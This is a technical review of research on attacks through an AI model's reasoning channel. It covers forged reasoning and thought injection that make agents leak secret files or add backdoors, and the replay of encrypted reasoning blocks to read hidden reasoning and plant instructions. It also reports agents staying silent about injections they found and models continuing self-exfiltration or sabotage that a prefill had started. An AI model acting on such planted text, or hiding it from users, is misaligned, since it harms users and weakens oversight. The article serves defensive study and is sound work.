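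In a broader test, the researchers moved user text from user tags to tool tags in 200 conversations, using four models. The text's user score stayed between 76% and 88% when it should have fallen to about zero, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. The tags had some effect, since the user score on gpt-oss-20b fell from 99.7% to 87.6%.

For the system role, position mattered more than style. Text at the start of the stream scored close to 100% as system text even without tags, while a real system prompt that began at the 100th token scored 5%. This fits the earlier finding by Wang, Jiang and colleagues that models give special weight to whatever comes first.

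### Probe readings and attack success

The forgeries averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because the forger included more of the typical features than real reasoning contains. Rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose lowered the average to 29%. Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attempts, half in the original style and half rewritten, by reasoning score. The attack succeeded in 9% of the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the highest.

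They also removed one feature of the style at a time:

| What the rewriting removed | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| One typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| The whole style | 20% | 10% |

They describe these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was over 80%, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the exact levels. Sentence structure mattered most. Replacing one phrase lowered success by 19 percentage points, though a human reader would hardly notice the change.

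The next experiment used ordinary prompt injection, with no forged reasoning. The researchers put 212 different wrappers around the same command, an instruction to send a secret file to an outside server. Some wrappers labeled the text as the user's in plain words, some imitated chat markers from other models, and some contained nothing relevant. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone and ran 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

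Perhaps wrappers that claim to quote the user are simply better attacks, and the user score only identifies them. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model that takes account of the role each wrapper claims. If p is the chance of success and u is the user score from 0 to 1, then for a wrapper that claims to contain the assistant's words

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × u

A user score of 0.2 gives a 28% chance of success, and a score of 0.5 gives 70%. Claiming to quote the user adds 0.84 to the right-hand side, about as much as raising the user score by 0.14. The score therefore predicts success well beyond what the wrapper's claim explains.

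### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can show that the model's internal state contains information about a role, and its reading can predict what the model will do, but it can't show that the model uses this information. The probe also must divide its probability among five roles, with no option for "none of these", so a reading of 85% for reasoning means that the state looks more like reasoning than like the other four roles.

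*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between detecting a signal and using it to change behaviour. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a user had asked a model to carry out a command or only to summarise a note that contained it. The probes still worked when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so they weren't relying on the format alone.

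Then they took pairs of prompts, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and swapped only the part of the model's internal state that lies along the role direction. In layers 8 to 16 of a Qwen model, where a probe could already read the role, the swap never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice 82–98% of the time.

The role direction was much less useful against actual injections. Editing along it left the success rate of attacks in a simulated workplace near its starting level of 34.6%. Yu and colleagues estimated a different direction by comparing runs in which attacks succeeded with runs in which they failed, and editing along that direction lowered the rate to 21.2%. The role information that a probe can detect may therefore not be what determines whether an attack works.

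Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared an adapted role probe with four other internal signals on newer Qwen and Gemma models. They scored each signal by the chance that it rates a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role probe reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. Role readings therefore still have some connection to attack success on newer models. But a method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion is probably only part of why injections work.

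### A second set of experiments, with thinking tags

In November 2026, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested forged reasoning on newer open-weight models. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, they call the attack thought injection. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they tested every forgery both with and without typed thinking tags around it.

In their first study, the system prompt contained 150 invented customer records and a rule against revealing them. The user's message contained a short forged thought, such as that the model had already checked the user's identity, and then asked for the data. The researchers wrote 100 such messages for use on any model and sent each one ten times under each condition. They counted a run as a success if any complete value from the records appeared in the model's reasoning or answer.

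| Model | Without thinking tags | With thinking tags | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% | +9.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% | −1.2 |

The tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM, raised it moderately on one Qwen model and made no clear difference on the other.

In the second study, an agent had to summarise a business document in which the attacker had hidden text. The text was meant to make the agent either open a connection that let an outsider read secret files, or add a backdoor to a software project and upload it. The researchers wrote the text in three voices, including those of the target model's own reasoning and a user giving instructions. For the reasoning voice, they asked each target model outright to do the malicious tasks and copied the reasoning it produced. The user's instructions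 presented the same tasks as a security exercise.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the whole attack. The figures in brackets show the percentage in which its final response to the user didn't mention the hidden text, whether or not the attack succeeded. Each combination had 50 runs.

| Voice of the hidden text | Thinking tags | MiniMax-M2.5, secret files | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, secret files | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
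|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | Yes | 42 (71) | 50 (68) | 0 (92) | 2 (86) |
| MiniMax's reasoning | No | 8 (65) | 10 (40) | 0 (22) | 0 (42) |
| GLM's reasoning | Yes | 20 (80) | 14 (77) | 16 (100) | 0 (90) |
| GLM's reasoning | No | 6 (91) | 2 (84) | 2 (98) | 0 (90) |
| A user | Yes | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 0 (18) | 0 (4) |
| A user | No | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (6) |

Text written in the user's voice failed in all 400 runs, and putting thinking tags around it didn't help. Reasoning written in the model's own voice worked best, and on MiniMax the tags made it about five times as effective.

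The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of voice. Text copied from a model's own reasoning contains its plan for the task as well as its style, and Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that either could have helped. The version in the user's voice also had headings and a list of steps, like a conventional injection, which newer models have probably learned to recognise.

### What the agents told their users

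The agents almost always warned the real user about hidden text that sounded like a user, but they usually said nothing about hidden text that sounded like reasoning. In the secret-files task, GLM-5.2 never mentioned hidden text written in its own voice with thinking tags, although the attack succeeded in only 16% of those runs. Even when the attack failed, the user wasn't told that someone had planted text in the document.

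Illendula and colleagues conclude that thinking tags make agents less likely to disclose an injection. Their results clearly support this for MiniMax's reasoning on GLM-5.2, where removing the tags cut the share of silent runs from 92% to 22% in one task and from 86% to 42% in the other. For text in GLM's voice, the tags made little difference or slightly increased disclosure. The voice of the text had a more consistent effect than the tags.

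*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar result for text inserted directly into the reasoning. When the researchers asked models why their answers had changed, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints. Asking an agent what influenced it is therefore a poor way to detect an attack.

A company that checks only final answers can also miss leaked data. In the first Texas study, 21% of the successful runs revealed customer data only in the model's reasoning.

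### Why the two papers disagree about tags

Both papers find that style matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues found that tags had little influence, but Illendula and colleagues found that tags had a large influence on some models.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two papers tested different tags. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine tags around a passage and found that the tags did little to correct a misleading style. Illendula and colleagues left the genuine tags alone and typed imitation ones inside the passage. An imitation tag is one more cue that an attacker controls, like a reasoning style or a sentence claiming to quote the user. Ye and colleagues also found, in an experiment with 212 wrappers, that typed claims about a role can make attacks more successful, so their theory allows for imitation tags that work.

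The typed tags may also have become real control tokens. Many tokenizers convert typed tags into reserved tokens by default, and the Texas paper doesn't report how its software handled them. If the conversion happened on only some models, it could explain part of the variation. Repeating the tests with the tags split into ordinary tokens would show whether it does.

Another possibility is that tags had little room to improve the attack on the gpt-oss models, since plain forgeries already succeeded on more than 80% of requests. There was far more room on MiniMax, where plain forgeries succeeded 8–10% of the time. Models also differ in how they respond to typed thinking tags. In the ChatInject experiments, adding them made the attack more successful on Qwen3 and slightly less successful on gpt-oss.

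Two studies show that genuine labels can have a strong effect when the text has no distinctive style. *The Self-Correction Illusion* put the same wrong claim about a mathematics problem in different roles. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it was in the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust the memory without checking it raised the rate for stored memory to 70%.

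Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed neutral descriptions in assistant, user and system messages and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of the models, the internal states for the assistant message were clearly distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13, including both gpt-oss models, could also correctly say that they had written the assistant message. The genuine label therefore affects gpt-oss-20b's internal states, even though a strong style can outweigh it.

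The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that thinking tags matter only in models with such an internal mark. All three models in the first Texas study were among the seven, but the tags had a large effect on one, a moderate effect on another and none on the third. The mark that Li and colleagues measured also concerns the assistant's messages in general, not its reasoning in particular.

In one check, Li and colleagues removed the empty reasoning block that Qwen's template puts before an earlier assistant message. With reasoning turned off, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B recognised the message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. In that mode, recognition depended mostly on the thinking tags, so an outsider who can get real thinking tags into the stream would have a strong signal to exploit.

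### Protecting the reasoning channel

A provider can keep outsiders from writing in the reasoning channel by refusing prefill, offering no field for reasoning, and tokenizing every message so that nobody outside can create a control token. But outsiders can still put text that looks like reasoning in a user message or a document, and some models will act on it as if it were their own reasoning.

Based on figures from Illendula and colleagues, removing typed thinking tags would have prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks on MiniMax in MiniMax's voice, and most of those on GLM-5.3-Flash. They call this defence unreliable because forgeries without tags still succeeded in up to 12% of runs in the first study and 10% in the second. Removing the tags takes little effort, so services should do it without relying on it as their only defence.

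They propose screening documents and tool results for text that reads like the deployed model's reasoning. Rewording can defeat this filter, like any other that looks for a style. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes tests of an existing filter against forged reasoning in agents. The filter cut the success rate of basic forgeries from 100% to 0%, but did almost nothing against reworded ones, which succeeded at least 98% of the time on GPT-4o with or without it. The paper's own defence checks what the agent did and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It stopped both kinds of forgery in those tests.

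Ye and colleagues suggest using probes to detect attacks by comparing the role a passage should have with the role the probe predicts. An operator needs the model's weights to do this. At the accuracy Gupta and Tembey measured, such a detector would either miss many attacks or often block harmless documents, so it would work better as one warning sign among several.

Developers can also train models to recognise forgeries. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted their attack. They think these models have learned to distrust anything that sounds like reasoning, including their own, and haven't learned to perceive roles correctly. They worry that a model that distrusts its own reasoning will act on it less consistently, which would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. This concern is reasonable, but they haven't measured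 the effect.

Genuine labels do affect many models, and the newest closed ones resist this particular forgery. Willison (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence in reading the paper as confirming that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from a user's. But a provider still can't assume that a model will resist a forgery in a style it hasn't seen, so an agent that can send files or change code needs controls outside the model, such as asking the user to approve those actions.

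## Encrypted reasoning blocks and Anthropic's preserved thinking rule

DeepSeek lets customers read and edit a model's reasoning, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt it. Their customers store a block of unreadable characters and return it with the next request, so they can't write the model's reasoning themselves. But until the summer of 2026, they could move a genuine block from one conversation to another. Researchers used this to read reasoning the companies had hidden and to plant instructions that users couldn't see. Anthropic has since limited what many of its customers can change in their own conversations.

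### Why customers store text they can't read

For a model to continue its reasoning after a tool call, someone has to store that reasoning between requests. If the provider stores it, the provider has to pay for the storage, and some customers have agreements that bar the provider from keeping any of their data. Sending the reasoning to the customer avoids both problems.

Providers encrypt the reasoning largely to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The reasoning is better training material than the final answer alone because it shows how the stronger model reached that answer. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, also see some safety benefit in encryption. Developers train models to keep dangerous details out of their answers but not necessarily out of their reasoning, because such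 training could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

In Claude's thinking blocks, a field called `signature` contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. According to Anthropic, another field can hold a readable summary written by a different model. On recent models this field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary, and the API then ignores anything the customer writes there.

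The `signature` field also lets the API verify that Claude generated a block, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Providers don't publish the details, but the blocks look like the output of a standard kind of encryption that uses a secret key both to scramble the text and to compute a checksum. A customer who changes the scrambled text can't compute a matching checksum without the key, so the API rejects the block.

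A valid block therefore proves that the provider made it and that nobody has altered it. To confirm that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears, the provider must also include the conversation in the check.

### Green's tests in May

On 29 May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to check whether encrypted reasoning blocks were reused outside their original context. Every attempt to alter the encrypted text caused an error, but unaltered blocks worked out of order, in other sessions and even in other customers' accounts. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

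An API can accept a block that has no effect on the model, so Green also looked for signs that the models read the blocks. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the block to a new session in a different account, and the number appeared in the reply although nobody had asked for it. But when Green had told a model to keep something out of its answers, the model mostly kept it out, even after Green moved the block.

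Green also found a leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. An application's instructions contained a secret, and Green asked the model to do a long calculation if a particular bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the long calculation produced a bigger block and a slower reply, which revealed the bit.

OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the results. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, arguing that it is better to fix such a gap before someone finds a use for it.

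### Reading the hidden reasoning

By July, Panfilov and colleagues had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by giving their encrypted reasoning blocks to weaker models from the same companies. The companies had trained their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but some cheaper models could read the same blocks and had weaker safeguards. The exception was Claude Fable 5, whose blocks no other Claude model in the test could read.

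Panfilov and colleagues checked the recovered text by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed, on 120 programming problems per model. In a post for the security company Snyk, co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner gives a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of the recovered texts within 5% of the original length. A matching length doesn't prove that every word is right, and the researchers had no original text to check the wording against. But some of the recovered texts contained passwords and other details that the weaker model could hardly have guessed.

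Many of those details belonged to other people. Developers often publish records of their agents' work, including the encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning. They used a language model to search these for private information and found 367 personal details and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys. Sensitive information appeared in 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the records.

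Some of the personal details belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but real users' sessions yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. By the researchers' broadest count, the real sessions contained 704 sensitive items, 64 of which did not appear in the visible conversation. Users may have deleted some of these from the readable text before publishing the records.

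Asking an agent to clean up a conversation could even cause a leak. The agent would reread the history and list the secrets to remove in its encrypted reasoning. The user would then publish a record that looked clean but still contained the encrypted list.

### Planted instructions

An outsider can't forge a block, but could get a model to write one that contains a harmful instruction. Panfilov and colleagues obtained a block in which OpenAI's o4-mini had accepted an instruction to back up PowerPoint files to an outside server. They put the block into an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that adds a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to the server.

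In a longer test, the researchers planted a reasoning block from Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a recorded research task. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the task, it uploaded its notes to their server after every change. A real attack could target someone who downloads a published session to avoid paying to repeat the work.

Both tests are demonstrations without a success rate, so they don't show how often such an attack would work. They show that a valid signature gives little protection against it, since both blocks were genuine. The false reasoning in the forgeries that Ye and colleagues tested was visible, so a filter could search for it, but neither the user nor the user's filters can read a planted block. A careful user might still notice the upload command in the finished script.

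The researchers told the providers about the attacks before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Beurer-Kellner says the providers tightened their checks on the blocks, for example by including information about the session.

Blocks that people have already published remain online. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys. This would make those blocks permanently unreadable, but it would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions with their reasoning intact. They also advise people to remove all reasoning blocks before publishing a record of an agent that had access to private information.

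### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic announced a stricter check, called preserved thinking, for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. In its support article *Preserved thinking*, the company says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and commonly alter the earlier turns of a conversation. Altering those turns could let a user get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic calls the technique publicly documented but doesn't mention the preprint.

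Anthropic said in its September guide for developers, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, that it planned to enforce the check for every account on future models. It has since done so for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Accounts that can't change earlier context | Blocks work only in the account that made them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
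| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created from 31 August | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created from 31 August | No |

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, describes how the company ties an encrypted reasoning block to the earlier context, the model and, for some models, the account.

### The tie to earlier context

A reasoning block is valid only if it follows the same system prompt, tool descriptions and messages that preceded it when Claude wrote it. A provider could enforce this with a checksum, though this is a simplified illustration and not Anthropic's published design.

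Suppose the provider turns each piece of a conversation into a number. The system prompt is 12, the user's question is 5 and the reasoning block is 20. The provider's secret key is 7. To compute the checksum, it multiplies each number by its position, adds the results, multiplies the total by the key and keeps the remainder after division by 101:

7 × (1 × 12 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 20) = 574, which leaves a remainder of 69

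The provider sends the block to the customer with the checksum 69. If the customer later changes the question from 5 to 6, the provider computes a different number when the block comes back:

7 × (1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 20) = 588, which leaves a remainder of 83

The numbers don't match, so the provider knows that something has changed. A checksum over the block alone would miss the edit:

| Conversation | Checksum of the block alone | Checksum of the block and all earlier text |
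|---|---|---|
| Original question | 39 | 69 |
| Edited question | 39 | 83 |

The blocks Green tested behaved as if the providers used the middle column. A real system would use a cryptographic function, because anyone could work out the key to this one from a few examples.

The customer can still add new messages at the end, since the checksum covers only what came before the block. An edit near the beginning invalidates every block after it.

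When a block fails this check, the API returns error 400 with a message that the block is "bound to a different conversation". Retrying the same request produces the same error. The customer can choose a setting that makes the API drop the mismatched block and all the thinking blocks after it. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the API's response lists the dropped blocks. For older accounts on Fable 5.1, Anthropic records the mismatch but doesn't act on it unless the customer asks it to.

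### The ties to model and account

Each Claude model can read only some other models' blocks. In general, a more capable model can read a less capable one's reasoning but not the reverse. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from any Fable model. This prevents the method used in the August preprint, which had a weaker model reveal a stronger one's reasoning.

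A mismatch of this kind doesn't cause an error. The API leaves the block out of that request and doesn't charge for it, so the new model works without the earlier reasoning and may repeat work. If the customer kept the block, the original model can read it again later. This can happen without any decision by the customer. When a safety classifier stops a Fable model and the system passes the request to a fallback model, the fallback can't read the reasoning so far.

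According to Anthropic's documentation, older models (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors) can still read one another's reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to read the reasoning of Opus 4.8, so a different safeguard probably stops that attack now.

The account tie applies to the four models marked "Yes" in the table above. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it without an error. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. An account is the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock and the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API.

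Anthropic's stated reasons for this tie are that it helps keep a shared or leaked record from exposing the reasoning inside it, and makes it harder for distillers to move collected blocks to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's customers can let OpenAI store the reasoning, or keep it themselves and send it back in later requests. For the second option, OpenAI's API reference page *Input Items* lists encrypted reasoning as an optional part of the output. In a forum thread, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, one customer explains that their agreement with OpenAI rules out storing data. Their requests therefore can't refer to an earlier response on OpenAI's servers and have to include the encrypted reasoning.

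At least in 2025, customers couldn't get encrypted reasoning for responses that OpenAI had stored. A developer reported this in another thread, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. The developer needed stored responses for slow background jobs, but also wanted encrypted reasoning in order to move conversations between projects and continue them after more than 30 days.

OpenAI also encrypts the shortened conversations that its compaction service returns. Customers can't simply read them to check whether an important instruction was kept.

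### Google's thought signatures

Google calls its encrypted reasoning "thought signatures." Google Cloud's documentation page *Thought signatures* compares them to a saved game, because the model uses the signature to resume its reasoning after stopping to call a tool.

Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide to its Gemini API, says customers must include these signatures in their requests when Gemini 3 calls tools. A request without a required signature fails with error 400, but the API checks only the current turn, which starts with the user's latest ordinary message. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Signatures on ordinary text are optional, though leaving them out may make the answers worse.

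Google also documents exceptions to the signature requirement. Gemini 3 Pro Image doesn't return an error if a signature is missing. For other Gemini 3 models, Google publishes two fixed phrases that customers can send in place of a signature to skip the check. The phrases are meant for tool calls that Gemini didn't make, such as calls from another company's model or calls carried out by the customer's own software. Google strongly discourages using them, and its cloud documentation describes doing so as a last resort that harms performance.

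The exception lets a customer put an invented tool call in the model's turn, but not write the reasoning behind it. Google's published check therefore seems designed mainly to stop customers from losing reasoning by accident, whereas Anthropic's is designed to stop them from reusing it on purpose. Google may also run checks it doesn't describe, since the attacks from the August preprint stopped working on Gemini too.

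Even a check for missing signatures can break software. In the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer describes an agent that crashed whenever it used several tools in a row. The developer suspected that Google's own agent software removed the signatures before saving the conversation to a database.

### How much copying the rule prevents

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model can gain abilities that help with cyberattacks or weapons development without the safeguards Anthropic built around them. That is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning from competitors. The support article gives no figures for how much distillation depended on edited conversations.

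Panfilov and colleagues estimate in their preprint that copying 10,000 pieces of reasoning by having Claude Haiku 4.5 read them would have cost about $720. If the blocks came from published records, someone else had already paid for the stronger model to produce them, and monitoring that model would have shown nothing unusual.

The researchers also looked for signs that developers of open models had already trained on such reasoning. They prefilled the reasoning of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, with the first 1% of the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same question. Kimi then wrote the rest of its reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers scored the overlap in words and short phrases between Kimi's answers and the start of Claude's answers, from 0 to 1, and repeated the test with another open model, Inkling.

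| Model and type of question | Without the prefill | With the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi's answers became more like Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly changed. Prefilling Kimi with Inkling's reasoning had no clear effect either, so Kimi doesn't just imitate whatever prefill it gets. The researchers say this can't establish that Kimi was distilled from Claude. Kimi might have picked up Claude's style from Claude's visible answers, which are common on the internet.

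Anthropic ties reasoning blocks to the model and to the earlier context, which makes it much harder to extract genuine reasoning in bulk. A distiller can no longer put a captured block into an invented conversation or pass a new model's block to a weaker model. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the context tie doesn't stop someone from replaying an entire conversation unchanged and asking for the reasoning at the end. But because of the model tie, that request has to go to a model that can read the block, usually the one that wrote it or a more capable one. Anthropic's newest models may refuse such requests, which have a separate refusal category.

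Accounts created before 31 August can still edit conversations with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because most distillation abuse comes from them. Distillers can also train on reconstructed reasoning instead of the genuine reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. No rule about thinking blocks can prevent this method, because it uses only text that the customer is allowed to read.

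### What customers lose

Trimming old context is probably the most common practice that the rule disrupts. An agent that works for hours fills its context, so its software replaces old messages with a summary, which changes the text before every later reasoning block. Anthropic now offers a test version of this summarizing that runs on its own servers and keeps the most recent turns word for word. Customers who want to write their own summaries have to give up the reasoning that followed the replaced text.

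Some developers cause the same problem by updating the system prompt or the list of tools as an agent moves from one stage of a task to the next. They can now add a system message at the end instead, and Anthropic is testing a way to add or remove tools without changing earlier turns. Most such software can be adapted, but its developers may not know it needs to be. A company that makes an agent tool probably tests it with an old account and sees no error, while its newest users get one. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, warns that some of them already return the error and that the rest could start at any time. It advises developers to add to the end of a conversation and never edit what came before.

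Customers already had a financial reason to avoid such edits. Anthropic charges less to reuse text it has recently processed, and an edit prevents it from reusing anything after the edited point. On Fable 5.1, reusing 200,000 tokens costs $0.05, while processing them again at the ordinary input price costs $2.00. Developers who watched these costs probably edited early messages only when it was worth the expense.

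Removing secrets is harder to work around. Suppose a user pastes a password into the second message of a 40-message conversation and then asks for its removal. The developer can delete it from the readable text, but Claude may have repeated it in any later thinking block. Since the developer can't read those blocks, Anthropic advises removing every one after the password first appeared, which leaves Claude without nearly all its earlier reasoning. The August findings show that this advice is sensible even without the new rule. The loss comes more from the encryption than from the tie to earlier context, because a developer who could read the blocks could at least find the ones that contained the password.

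Encryption also leaves customers dependent on summaries to understand what a model did. Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with the recovered reasoning and found that a considerable number of the summaries were misleading. On one competition problem, the summary for Claude Opus 4.8 described a methodical solution, but the recovered reasoning began by recognising the problem and stating the answer before trying to solve it. A customer who relied on the summary would have overestimated how much of the work was original.

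The account tie gives customers the most benefit with the smallest drawbacks. It protects people who publish their agents' records by mistake, and it makes a planted block useless to an attacker unless the victim's account is linked to the attacker's. Its main drawback is that customers can't share a session, including its reasoning, with someone at another organisation.

Tying a reasoning block to earlier context mostly protects Anthropic, and it causes problems for customers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. It helps those customers in one way, because an attacker can no longer hide an instruction by moving a block away from the text that led to it. The block stays valid only if that text remains in the conversation, where the victim or a filter can find it.

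Providers could get much of the same protection by keeping the reasoning on their own servers and giving customers only a random identifier. Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust solution, though it requires more storage and a more complicated API. It also doesn't suit customers who need the provider to store nothing. This last problem matters less for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic already requires most of that model's customers to accept 30 days of data retention.

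The model must be able to read the reasoning to continue from it, wherever the provider keeps it. Someone may therefore still get the model to reveal it, so customers shouldn't treat an encrypted block as a safe place for a secret.

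## Researchers who write the model's turn in order to test it

Encrypting reasoning and withdrawing prefill keep out researchers as well as attackers. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles a wrong step, a half-finished theft or a word it didn't choose could wait a long time for one to occur naturally. By writing it into the model's turn, the researcher can test it immediately, then repeat the test with a single detail changed.

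### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

A model that reasons before it answers may have settled on the answer first and then written reasoning to fit, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They kept a model's reasoning up to a chosen step and replaced that step with a wrong one. The model continued from there and then gave its answer.

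Suppose a question asks how many pens there are in four boxes of six plus five loose ones. The model writes that 4 × 6 = 24, adds 5 and answers 29. A researcher changes the first step to 4 × 6 = 26. If the model now answers 31, the answer depended on that step. If it still answers 29, the written step may have made no difference.

Over many questions, the measure is

Match rate = (questions with the same answer before and after the mistake) / (all questions)

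A low match rate means the reasoning is less post-hoc. In multiple-choice tests, the altered reasoning sometimes led to a number that wasn't among the options. Lanham and colleagues found that the model then often chose the nearest option, which suggests it was following the altered reasoning.

A high match rate is harder to interpret, because the model keeps writing after the mistake and can correct it. In the pens example, it might write that 4 × 6 is really 24 and go on to reach 29. The answer would then match even though it depended heavily on the reasoning.

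A later study, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), prevents such corrections by deleting everything after the altered step. It uses questions on tracking syntax, logic and arithmetic that the model first answered correctly, and creates up to five altered versions of each piece of reasoning, with the mistake in different places. It also examines the model's internal states, and uses the term "reasoning horizon" for the point where the reasoning most influences the answer.

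If researchers delete the later steps, the answer may change because steps are missing rather than because one is wrong. A fair comparison would cut the reasoning at the same place without adding a mistake.

Both designs need the same access as Thinking Intervention, which inserts guidance into a model's reasoning. If a closed model encrypts its native reasoning, outsiders therefore can't use either design on that reasoning.

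### Starting a model partway through misbehaviour

Safety researchers also want to know what a model does once it has begun to misbehave, but well-trained models seldom start misbehaving. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on this. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 would generally continue once it believed it had started to copy itself off the company's servers. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who in this case was an earlier instance of the model.

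*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of this kind, which used 500 invented records of AI agents doing things such as stealing model weights, sabotaging research or opening data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records and revised them until they passed Claude Sonnet 4's check of whether they looked real.

The researchers cut each record off just before a late message that contained misbehaviour. They gave the earlier part to the model under test as its own history, along with the original tools, and let it write one more message. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new message continued the misbehaviour and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

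GPT-5.2 declined to continue about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size did. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger but slightly older than Haiku 4.5, declined only about 76% of the time. Models admitted what had happened far less often, so an agent could stop partway through a theft without telling the user what it had already done. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted it most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

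It would be hard for a badly behaved model to cheat this test consistently, because it would have to recognise planted histories, object to them every time, and never object by accident to something it had really done. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model could score well for several reasons. It may be better behaved, or better at recognising wrongdoing. It may also have detected that it didn't write the earlier messages, or that it is taking a test, and in either case its score would be misleading.

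### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used inserted text to study that kind of recognition directly. Lindsey works at Anthropic and could change Claude's internal state as well as its text.

In the main example, Lindsey prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with the word "bread", which did not fit the conversation. On the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but changed the model's internal state before the reply by adding a pattern that represents bread. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

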